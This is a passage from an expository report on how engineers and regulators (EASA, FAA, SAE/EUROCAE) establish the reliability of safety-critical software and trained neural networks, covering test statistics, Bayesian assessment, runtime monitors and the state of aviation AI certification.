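Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why debugging slows down. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In the tests of one command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

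Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version is wrong once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at one run per second, the chance of a system failure in any hour is then about one in 100 million. If the errors are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

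Butler and Finelli described an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini pointed to a likely reason: some inputs are hard for everybody, so where one team makes a mistake, another is more likely to make one too. Testing cannot show whether the versions of a very reliable system fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a team could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

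Testers can speed up the testing of systems that receive few inputs in service, such as an emergency shutdown system that acts only on demand. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which handles one input a day in service, and which testers can feed ten inputs a second, needs only about 16 months of testing to reach their target. Faster testing doesn't help with a flight control computer, which already handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use.

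Cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged this but thought that it shifted the doubt to the simulator and to the program that checks whether each answer is right. They noted that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years before. A simulated test of that claim would need three billion demands, and an error in the checking program could hide a failure in any of them.

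### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use, that each hour of testing is a separate trial, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions often fail in practice.

A manufacturer might test the runway network for 300,000 hours without a failure, all in places without snow. The formula would then give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours. If an airline uses the network on routes where 1% of the flying is over snow, and the network fails once in 100 hours over snow, the overall rate is one in 10,000 hours, ten times the limit the manufacturer believed it had shown. The test result is still correct for flying without snow. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed that the reliability of the same operating system differed greatly from one site to another, and that nobody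 knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

Separate trials are also hard to get. A hundred cars that each drive for an hour through the same city on the same dry afternoon meet much the same conditions, so they provide less information than a hundred hours in different weather and traffic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what an assessor can still conclude when successive miles may resemble one another. It shows that confidence in a driving system can keep rising towards certainty even though the record contains failures. This matters for learned driving software, which the paper assumes will never be free of faults.

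Updates cause the most practical trouble, because manufacturers of trained components issue them often. Suppose a manufacturer runs 100 units day and night and installs new weights every month. Each version accumulates about 73,000 hours, which can support a claim of no more than one failure in about 24,000 hours, however many years the programme lasts. To count the earlier versions' hours as well, the manufacturer has to argue that the new weights did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that testing can rule out such damage only if a long test is started again. A programmer who changes one line of well-separated code can often give reasons why the rest of the program will behave as before, but this is harder after retraining, which may change every weight in a network.

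### The case of self-driving cars

Showing safety through testing is less difficult for cars than for aircraft, because people die much more often per hour of travel on the roads. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock (2016) used that rate as the benchmark in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

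That minimum assumes a fleet with a perfect record. If the cars kill people about as often as human drivers do, and a regulator wants to know the rate to within 20%, the fleet has to drive until 96 people have died. Kalra and Paddock estimate that this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. A few million failure-free miles would be enough to compare the cars with human drivers on reported injuries or on crashes, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths and crashes are more common still.

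The number of years needed depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. If 100,000 people each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and robotaxi companies have since driven very large distances in much this way. A fleet of that size, however, is already in service, and its passengers and the pedestrians around it are part of the test. Its mileage can justify keeping the system on the road or expanding its use, but it comes too late for the first approval, which Kalra and Paddock were asking about. The software will also have changed many times in 14 years.

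### How much a good design shortens the test

The calculation so far leaves out everything the engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge. The assessor states a degree of belief that the system is good enough, then revises it using the test results.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied a cautious version to the RAND example in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Suppose the developer aims to build a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the assessor is 90% sure, before any road testing, that the developer has succeeded. The assessor has no definite view about the other 10%, so Zhao and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a car that misses the goal has a death rate only just above the human rate. Such a car is unacceptable but hard to detect, because it fails almost as rarely as an acceptable one.

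The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and 69 million such miles roughly double them, which is enough. If the assessor is only 10% sure at the start, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and have to rise by a factor of 171 to reach 19 to 1, so the fleet has to drive 476 million miles without a death. The classical answer of 275 million miles lies between the two.

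Good prior evidence therefore cuts the test to a quarter, which helps a car company a lot but makes little difference in aviation. For a catastrophic failure in an airliner, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in a rate 100 times better than the target would still need about 755 million hours of testing, which would take a thousand airliners some 250 years. An assessor who started with 95% confidence would need no test, so as the required test shrinks to a feasible length, approval depends more on the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues add that, under their method, no amount of driving can support a claim of better safety than the developer's original goal, because the assessor has stated no reason to believe such a claim.

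Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting belief on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The subsystem contains no machine learning, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. This approach still requires someone to understand part of the car well enough to vouch for it.

A developer's reputation is a weaker basis for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method of building software that has succeeded in all n past projects. If an assessor starts with no opinion of the method, the expected chance of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11 in 12, leaving about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. They also found that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

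Confidence based on analysis also deserves some suspicion. In a talk to dependability researchers, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) started from the observation that intensive and expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities "are so often wrong". An assessor who had trusted those analyses would have started with odds much too high and stopped the test too soon.

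### What understanding adds

Some machine learning specialists still think that approval should centre on testing. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticised the draft EU AI Act for requiring extensive documentation but no measurement of performance. They want developers to define precisely the domain in which the system will operate, set minimum performance based on a risk analysis, and then test on cases drawn at random from that domain. The cases have to be new, because if a developer tests successive versions on the same set of images, knowledge of those images influences the design and the results become meaningless. Nessler and colleagues compare their approach with randomised trials of medicines.

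They are right that documents cannot replace measurements, and their method gives a sound estimate of how often a network fails. Establishing a lower failure rate takes more cases. To show that the runway network is wrong in fewer than one image in 1,000 takes 3,000 fresh random images without an error, and one in a million takes 3 million. They write that among three or four inputs on which a network works there may be another on which it does not. This is their reason for testing, but it also limits what a test can show.

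Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to the FAA, points out that physical behaviour is continuous, so a few tests support conclusions about the untested values between them. If a beam holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will hold 15. Neither a neural network nor ordinary software offers that assurance, because a program can work on inputs 10 and 20 and fail on 15. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about all digital systems in 1993, when few safety-critical products contained a neural network.

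For hand-written software, reading the code partly makes up for what tests miss. Suppose every advisory from a collision-avoidance program has to pass through a check that blocks a climb advisory straight after a hard descent advisory. A reviewer who has confirmed this in the code knows that the rule holds in every encounter, including those nobody simulated, which no amount of testing could establish.

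Matching requirements to code also reveals code that tests miss. Testers usually derive tests from the requirements, so code that corresponds to no requirement may never run during a test. A reviewer who traces each line back to a requirement will find that code and can ask what it is for. A neural network has no such lines to trace, so an unwanted behaviour can stay hidden until an input triggers it.

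Understanding also lets engineers predict how a system will fail and protect against it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers cannot rely on testing alone, and must also understand how a system works, how it can go wrong, and why they should expect it to meet its critical requirements. They consider this understanding possible for conventional software. They would treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and have something outside those components check their outputs while the system runs. The assurance then rests on the design of the whole system and does not require anyone to explain the network.

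Pairing a network with a runtime monitor, a simpler component that watches it and switches to a safe fallback, seems the most promising way to use a network in a critical role, but it does not remove the need to know how the network fails. Suppose the runway network gives a dangerous output once in 100,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 10,000. Together they would have one accident in a billion hours. To demonstrate the monitor's rate with 95% confidence, the manufacturer has to show it catching 30,000 of the network's errors in a row. Collecting that many real errors would take three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system.

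The manufacturer can avoid the wait only by producing errors artificially, and it then has to know that these resemble real ones. It can instead use a monitor that works on a different physical principle, such as the radio beam from the runway, and argue that low sun or wet tarmac cannot affect both. Both arguments require understanding at least what causes the network's mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a monitor for perception may itself have to use AI, because perception is difficult without it. That would weaken the argument for independence, for the same reason that Knight and Leveson's programs failed together.

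### The limits of understanding

The lost justifications in TCAS II indicate that engineers do not know exactly how all traditional software works, although Bloomfield and Rushby claim they do. Littlewood and Strigini noted that mathematical proof also has limits, because it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 2011 they complained that hardly anyone had collected evidence on whether recommended development practices work, or on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

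Understanding how a system works does not establish how rarely it will fail, either. Nobody has shown, before an airliner enters service, that its software will cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours. The aviation software standard omits such probabilities because its drafters examined methods for estimating them and found none they could trust. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in a 1993 paper that regulators required a very low failure probability and, because nobody could prove it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some engineers later cited the paper in defence of the standard, reasoning that it was right not to ask for a number nobody could demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because they saw the lack of proof as a reason to state how much doubt remained.

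Their 2011 article does give a reason to value careful development. Recommended practice aims to prevent, find and rule out faults, so it is evidence that a program may have no dangerous faults at all. A program without faults does not fail, however long it runs. If an assessor has good reason to be 99% sure that a short shutdown program has no dangerous faults, there is at least a 99% chance that such faults will never cause an accident, whether the program runs for a year or for the lifetime of a thousand reactors. A network that recognises runways in photographs will make some mistakes, so its developer cannot use this argument and has to count the mistakes to show that they are rare enough.

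### Looking inside a trained network

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs. If they succeeded completely, the difference between a network and readable code would largely disappear. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that, as of February 2026, nobody can supply explanations of many AI systems' internal mechanisms "that are accepted as engineering proof of safety". Developers of these systems have to build their safety case from tests, statistics and a structured argument that connects the two.

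A partial explanation can still be useful. If researchers found that the runway network relies heavily on the white stripes painted at the start of the runway, the manufacturer could predict trouble with snow, worn paint and roads with similar markings, and test those cases directly. A failure would reveal a defect that random tests might have missed for years. The manufacturer would learn less from a pass, because the network may rely on something else in images the researchers didn't study. To count such a finding towards approval, an assessor would have to convert it into a starting belief of the kind Zhao and colleagues use, and would want to know how often similar explanations had proved correct in service.

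Where mathematical proof about a network is available, it provides stronger evidence than testing. Neogi notes that formal methods can provide guarantees for learned components but often do not scale to large ones. Nessler and colleagues would reserve them for cases in which someone can state the required behaviour explicitly. Collision avoidance comes close to such a case because it has few numerical inputs, but nobody can write a formula that picks out every image of a runway.

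### Where testing is enough

Test results can largely replace an understanding of how a system works when the acceptable failure rate is modest, the developer can define the conditions of use well enough to sample them, someone can tell when the system is wrong, and the product doesn't change after the test. For example, an automatic defibrillator that must withhold the shock for more than 99% of normal heart rhythms needs only about 300 random recordings of such rhythms without a mistake to show this with 95% confidence. The runway network used as a display aid in clear weather would need 3,000 hours of testing, and the supervised landing 300,000. In each case the test would work equally well on a network and on hand-written code, and the authority would have little reason to require an explanation of the mechanism beyond what it needs to be sure that the test conditions match those of use.

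For the pilotless landing, testing cannot show that either kind of software fails at most once in a billion hours. The manufacturer of a hand-written program can also offer readable code, traced requirements and perhaps a proof of some properties. These do not establish that failure rate either, but authorities have accepted them for decades. A manufacturer that offers only a good test record for a neural network has shown neither that failure rate nor the understanding that authorities have accepted in its place. It could compensate by adding a monitor that engineers understand, or by giving the network a role in which its errors matter less.

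Authorities can also limit how much they rely on software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance from 1991 that barred British nuclear inspectors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A test of 30,000 demands can support a claim of that failure rate. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection. The limit applied to all safety-critical software, however it was built.

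## What evidence do regulators accept when a component was trained, not designed?

A reviewer of hand-written aircraft software can trace each line of code through the requirements to what the aircraft must do. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA identifies the step where this tracing fails for a trained component.

The maker of the runway-detection network can write a requirement such as "report the position of the runway to within two metres". The lower-level requirements would have to describe how to find a runway in a picture, and nobody writes those. The trained weights take their place, and nobody can trace the weights to the higher-level requirement.

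Ordinary methods work again below that step. On the aircraft, the network is a program that multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and reviewers can check that program against the network's definition as strictly as they would check any other software. But this check would only show that the computer runs the network faithfully, so a network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway could still pass.

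### Where the usual evidence runs out

Testers of ordinary software measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If a program has a branch for snow and no test involves snow, the coverage tool reports that the branch was not run, and someone writes the missing test. In a neural network, every neuron contributes to some degree to every output. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test picture can therefore produce 100% coverage. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in getting trained components approved.

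Failure analysis has a similar problem. Engineers normally list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects up through the system. The FAA warns that the anomalous behaviour of a trained component "may not be identified, or even identifiable". It suggests stress-testing the network extensively by itself, then testing it further in the complete system and the aircraft. These tests would find some of the failures the analysis missed, but testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that the most critical functions need.

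Engineers can still set the assurance level in the usual way, because they can grade a wrong runway position by its effect without knowing what caused it. The FAA also expects its existing regulations to be adequate, since they require a system to perform its intended function and the designer to mitigate failures, whatever the technology. An aircraft that already has a standard airworthiness certificate must go through certification again before it can carry a trained component.

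Standards bodies had reached a similar conclusion by 2021, when SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* compared existing aviation standards with the way developers build learned components and outlined what a new standard would need. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still finds the existing standards insufficient because development has shifted from being driven by requirements to being driven by data.

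### Evidence about the training

EASA's response is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the training process. This work continues until there is adequate confidence that the network meets its requirements and handles inputs that were not in its training data.

EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a company that works on camera-based landing guidance. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. *CoDANN II* (2021), their joint report, turns the V into a W by adding stages for machine learning. For the runway network, the developer would first define the operating domain, then collect and label pictures, train the network, and check the training on separate pictures. Next, the developer would convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again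 there, because rounding the weights during conversion could change some of its answers. Someone independent would verify the data and the training.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list the objectives that a developer must meet. Pictures must be accurate, correctly labelled and complete enough for the operating domain. The developer must record how each version of the network came about, from raw pictures to final weights, so that an investigator can look for the cause of an error. If the computer or development tools change, the developer must analyse which checks to repeat.

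Completeness is hard to achieve even with a large collection. Suppose the developer describes each approach by eight properties (distance, height, sideways offset, sun angle, visibility, runway surface, markings and surroundings) and divides each into five bands. That gives 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. A collection of 100,000 pictures would leave at least 74% of them without an example. The developer has to argue that many of the missing combinations do not matter or that the network can handle them. The count also leaves out any property that nobody thought to list, such as a dirty lens.

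Filling the gaps is called generalisation, and EASA wants developers to put a number on it. Learning theory offers a simple formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network's true error rate exceeds its measured error rate by no more than

√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of pictures, drawn independently from the conditions of use, and k is the number of bits in the weights that the developer adjusted using those pictures. A network with a million 32-bit weights has a k of 32 million. With 100,000 training pictures and 95% confidence, the formula gives a gap of about 10.5. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so this result is uninformative. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 111 billion pictures.

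The gap falls to about 0.4 percentage points if the developer measures errors on 100,000 pictures that played no part in the training, because nothing was adjusted to fit them and k is therefore zero. EASA expects both such tests and theoretical analysis. According to EASA's slides, its MLEAP research project, which ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding, looked for concrete ways to meet the learning assurance objectives. The theory in its simple form adds little for a network of this size, so a developer will mostly depend on the separate pictures and on the argument that they resemble what the aircraft will encounter.

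EASA treats robustness separately. A robust network gives nearly the same answer when an image changes slightly, for instance through camera noise, and behaves acceptably in adverse conditions. A network that does well on average can still fail this test, because one speck on the lens might shift its estimate of the runway's position by fifty metres.

The explainability objectives still require some understanding of the network. Developers and certifiers need enough explanation to find faults and justify the network's behaviour, while pilots need enough to use its output properly. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the result. A heatmap centred on the runway is mildly reassuring, but it does not establish that the position is correct. EASA accepts less understanding of the network's internal logic than reviewers get from hand-written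 code, but where nobody can fully explain that logic, it expects additional safety measures to limit the remaining risk.

### Judging the process or the product

The FAA would put the weight elsewhere. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it worries about standards that concentrate on how developers built a network instead of evaluating the network they finally install. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics that developers should turn into requirements and then demonstrate for the finished system:

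- how closely the outputs agree with the expected ones
- how the network behaves both inside and outside its operating domain
- the expected size of its errors in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much an output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs

The FAA has a reasonable point, because a team can follow every step of a good process and still produce a network that fails in fog. Measuring the finished product would expose that failure. But measurements become less useful at higher assurance levels, where the necessary tests become impossibly long and aviation has relied on evidence about the development process. A developer at Level D could probably satisfy the regulator with the FAA's six characteristics. At Level B, the developer would have to rely much more on evidence about the process, and nobody yet has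 good evidence of how many dangerous errors learning assurance prevents.

The FAA is also exploring a more general approach with NASA, called Overarching Properties. The developer argues that the system's intended behaviour is the right one, that the system does what was intended, and that anything else it does is harmless. The FAA considers this last property, innocuity, the largest challenge for AI. In a neural network, an unwanted response to wet tarmac uses the same weights as the correct response to dry tarmac, so a reviewer cannot isolate it.

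### How far the rules have got

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act. EASA expects the new material to "maintain the current level of safety". Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says the proposal introduces technology-independent requirements instead of adapting existing regulations. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

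EASA's concept papers give developers an early view of what it will want. Its March 2024 paper defined AI very broadly, as technology that can generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations for objectives people set. The definition covered logic-based and statistical methods as well as machine learning, but the paper's guidance applied only to machine learning. A developer therefore needed the new evidence because the component was trained, and calling it AI made no difference.

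In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic. These techniques need different evidence. An engineer can read a modest set of rules and trace it to requirements, so much of the case for learning assurance does not apply to such rules. The draft also covers Level 3 AI, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's AI levels describe how people and machines divide the work, and a Level 3 system may have any assurance level from A to E.

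A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, has worked on the subject since 2019 and is writing an industry standard to go with these rules, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. If both authorities accept it, a manufacturer could submit the same evidence to each, as it does now with DO-178C for ordinary software. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month gave a target publication date of June 2026.

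The standard seems to be late. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, lists it as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 30 June 2026. The same page gives target dates in June 2027 for supporting information and a study of what reinforcement learning would need. Until the standard and the EASA rules are final, developers have to agree their evidence with the authorities project by project.

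### When there is a right answer to compare with

The amount of new evidence a trained component needs depends partly on whether engineers can already get the answer another way. The FAA plans to study three common uses of AI: replacing equations that are too slow to solve in flight, recognising features in images, and perceiving the surroundings. It also proposes an industry standard for validating some learned components using only their inputs and outputs.

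The collision-avoidance networks, which engineers can check against a table, belong to the first group, and the runway network belongs to the last. Existing methods are therefore much more useful for collision avoidance than for finding runways.

Mathematical proof can sometimes cover the inputs between the grid points. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which multiply their inputs by weights, add the products, and replace any negative sum with zero. If a unit computes 2x − y, where x lies between 1 and 2 and y lies between 0 and 1, the result always lies between 1 and 4. A program can calculate such ranges unit by unit through to the network's final scores. If the lowest possible score for "descend" is above the highest possible score for "climb", the network will score "descend" higher for every input in the starting range, including those nobody tested.

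This calculation is quick but often gives ranges that are too wide. If two units both output the same value x, between 1 and 2, their difference is always zero, but a program that keeps only the ranges calculates that the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 1. These overestimates can grow from layer to layer until the final ranges overlap and the program can't prove anything.

An exact method treats each unit as either on or off and solves the resulting equations for every combination. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, so a practical tool must rule out huge groups of them at once. That can work for a small network with a few numerical inputs. Some tools work only on certain types of network, and NASA researchers noted that some of their results applied only to ReLU networks.

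For the runway network, a tool might prove that no change of one brightness step per pixel in a particular picture moves the reported position by more than a metre. That would be valuable evidence of robustness to camera noise, but it would not show that the original position was right. Nor would it show that the network would recognise the same runway under snow, because nobody can express that change as a range of pixel values.

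### An argument in place of a checklist

The car industry has gone further than aviation in accepting that evidence must vary from one component to another. It now has three documents with different scopes. ISO 26262 covers whether engineers correctly built what they specified, and ISO 21448 covers whether the specified function is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI elements of road vehicles, filling a gap left by ISO 26262, which did not mention AI.

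*Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) quotes the starting point of ISO/PAS 8800, which is that its drafters did not think it possible to give detailed process or product requirements that would reduce the risk from AI to an acceptable level. They instead set out principles for building an assurance argument specific to each project.

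In such an argument, a developer might claim that a pedestrian detector is safe on city streets at up to 50 kilometres per hour. Smaller claims support the main one, for example that the test data include enough people in dark clothing, and each needs evidence. The developer also has to say what could make the claim false and how the design deals with it. A reviewer may accept the figures for people on foot but reject the whole argument because it leaves out wheelchair users.

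This method makes a developer explain why the evidence is relevant, which a checklist does not. But it sets no fixed amount of evidence to compare with the developer's, so the result depends heavily on a reviewer who knows what is missing. Joyce and colleagues recommend the document to aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers as an interim solution. Their slides describe a difficulty for all three fields, because learned models may be updated every few months or even weeks, while safety engineers are used to years between updates. Each update could invalidate part of the argument.

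### A monitor around the network

A developer can add a runtime monitor, which switches to a safe fallback if the network's output crosses a limit. The aim is to make the network's errors harmless instead of proving that the network is reliable. For the runway network, the monitor might compare the reported position with a radio beam and trigger a climb away from the runway when the two disagree.

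If the network fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 10,000, dangerous output gets through once in 10 million hours. That meets the target rate for a hazardous failure, although the network alone meets only the target for a minor one. This calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are unrelated to the network's failures and that the fallback always works.

Suppose instead that the monitor uses a second camera. Low sun makes up 1% of flying hours but causes 90% of the network's errors. The monitor misses one error in 100 in low sun and none at other times. Engineers who test it with artificial errors spread evenly over all flying conditions will correctly measure an average of one miss in 10,000. But because most real errors occur in low sun, dangerous output gets through about once in 111,000 hours, 90 times as often as the simple calculation suggests. The combination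 now only just meets the target for a major failure.

The fallback can also fail and cause an accident. If the monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours and catches a real failure once in 1,000, the fallback has to work 11 times in every 1,000 hours. A fallback that fails once in 1,000 uses would then cause an accident about once in 91,000 hours, even if the monitor catches nearly every real failure. Making the monitor more sensitive could make the aircraft less safe, because it would probably raise more false alarms.

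The FAA lists runtime monitoring as a research subject and asks why the backup should not be the main system if it can guarantee safe performance. In some designs, the backup can't do the whole job. A simple system may be very reliable at climbing away, which is easier than landing, but the aircraft must eventually land. Other designs have no good answer to the FAA's question. If a radio beam is accurate enough to land the aircraft whenever the network fails, the manufacturer needs a reason for having the network steer at all.

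Adding a monitor does not automatically justify looser requirements for the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction in level simply because the trained component is one part of a larger system. The developer would have to show in the safety assessment that the other parts limit the harm, as it would for conventional software. The main difficulty is errors common to several parts of a design, and EUROCAE lists guidance on them among the reports its engineers are still preparing.

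### Starting where less is at stake

The FAA wants developers to start with less critical functions and less critical flights. It uses the term "safety continuum" for the range of risks that society accepts for different kinds of flying, with scheduled passenger flights at the strict end and experimental aircraft and drones at the other. A developer can try a network on an experimental aircraft with less assurance than an airline would need. This allowance depends on the kind of operation, so an experimental aircraft with an unusual wing gets it too.

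Collins Aerospace took this route with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The usual algorithm needs a lot of computing, so the company replaced it with a compact neural network. A poor recommendation might waste fuel, but the pilot decides whether to follow it, and the function is at Level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the data and training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. They then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an issue paper, its usual document for settling novel questions in a particular project. The network still had to meet the full assurance expected at its level.

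This is a useful precedent for the kind of evidence a regulator will accept, but it is less useful for estimating how safe networks are. If airlines used the function for a million hours without a failure, they could claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in about 330,000 hours. That is well beyond what Level D needs but still far short of the target for Level B. The record would also come from a network that selects altitudes, so it would be weak evidence about one that reads camera pictures.

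EASA has similar aims. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes the agency's support for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Both authorities are starting with networks that developers freeze before use. The FAA has given low priority to systems that keep learning in service, and expected them to remain a research topic for more than three years from 2024. A network trained by reinforcement learning need not be such a system, because a developer can train it by trial and reward in a simulator and then freeze it.

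### What authorities have approved

Very few critical trained components have reached airliners. In late 2024, *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. The Collins agreement covers a means of compliance at Level D but does not approve a product. Daedalean's website dates the corresponding FAA and EASA papers for its neural networks to April 2022 and shows certification of a specific application as the next step.

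EASA has been close to its first AI approval for some time. Dubois's *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* reported that the agency's AI programme manager thought a system assisting a human could be certified in 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, also by Dubois, named the likely candidates as systems that warn pilots when they may run off the end of the runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

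Le Journal de l'Aviation (2026), in *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié*, reports that Embraer's runway overrun warning system received European certification for the E-Jet E2 family in July 2026. This can't be counted as the first approval of a trained component without knowing how Embraer built the system. A warning system of this type may contain no neural network, because engineers can calculate stopping distance from speed, height and runway conditions with ordinary equations.

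In its roadmap, the FAA describes the logic of ACAS Xa as a product of machine learning and cites it as an example of AI already in use. By that description, authorities have accepted AI in a function that needs Level B software. But ACAS Xa's logic is a fixed table, so a manufacturer could not rely on that approval to support a neural network merely because the FAA had used the same term for both.

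### Keeping trained components out of the most critical roles

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will initially accept no trained components at Levels A and B, the most demanding levels. Any training must also be supervised, with a correct answer supplied for each example, and must finish before the system enters service. The first edition of the joint industry standard has the same upper limit. Its drafters, who include representatives of the authorities, could not agree on guidance for Levels A and B.

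The limit applies to the trained component's own level, so an aircraft with other software at Level A can still use a network at Level D. EASA intends to revisit the limit as methods improve. IEC 61508's advice against AI at safety integrity level 2 and above, by contrast, applies to AI as a whole, so it covers readable rules as well as neural networks.

EASA's version fits the evidence better, but it still doesn't always match how strong the evidence is. The collision-avoidance network with its store of corrections would be at Level B, so it falls outside the limit even though engineers can check it at every grid point. A Level C network that interprets camera pictures is allowed, with much weaker evidence about its individual answers. A finer rule could admit Level B networks that had a complete reference to compare with and a proof about values between the reference points. EASA would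 then have to judge case by case whether a reference was complete, which is difficult for an authority that has approved few networks or none. A fixed limit is easier to apply while EASA gains experience, and it protects against developers who describe weaker evidence as equivalent.

### What the runway network would need

Manufacturers and authorities have worked on systems much like the runway network. The FAA and Daedalean published a research report in 2022 on neural-network landing guidance for small aircraft, and EASA's 2024 concept paper uses visual landing guidance as one of its worked examples. The table applies the methods described so far to the three roles.

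| Role | Level | Main evidence for the network | Present position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display aid in clear weather | D | A defined operating domain, suitable pictures, tests on separate pictures, and proof that the aircraft's computer runs the network faithfully | The FAA has agreed a means of compliance for a different function at this level |
| Supervised landing | C | The same with more rigour, tests of robustness, and evidence that the pilot will notice a wrong position in time | Within the limits of EASA's guidance and the draft standard |
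| Pilotless landing | A | All of this, plus an independent monitor, a second way to land, and an argument that nobody has yet agreed on | Outside both limits |

In the supervised landing, some of the most important evidence concerns the pilot. The developer could run simulator sessions in which the network places the runway 30 metres left of its true position, and measure how soon pilots disconnect the autopilot. The trials should include low sun and late errors. If pilots react too slowly in the last few seconds, the manufacturer will have to make the system hand over control earlier, because more pictures of runways will not solve the problem.

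For the pilotless landing, the manufacturer could try to move the critical work to parts that engineers understand. A conventional system would land the aircraft by radio beam, and the network would only supply an extra check or a small correction that a monitor keeps within safe limits. If the safety assessment showed that no output from the network could cause a crash, the network could be assigned a level below A. At an airport without a radio beam, though, the aircraft could land itself only by relying on the network, for which neither EASA's guidance nor the draft standard yet offers a route to Level A.

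## When can medical software avoid review because a clinician can check its reasoning?

US law does not treat a program as a medical device if a doctor or nurse can review the basis for its recommendations and it meets three other criteria. Its maker then needs no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. This goes further than aviation, where a system may need a lower assurance level if a pilot can notice an error and correct it in time.

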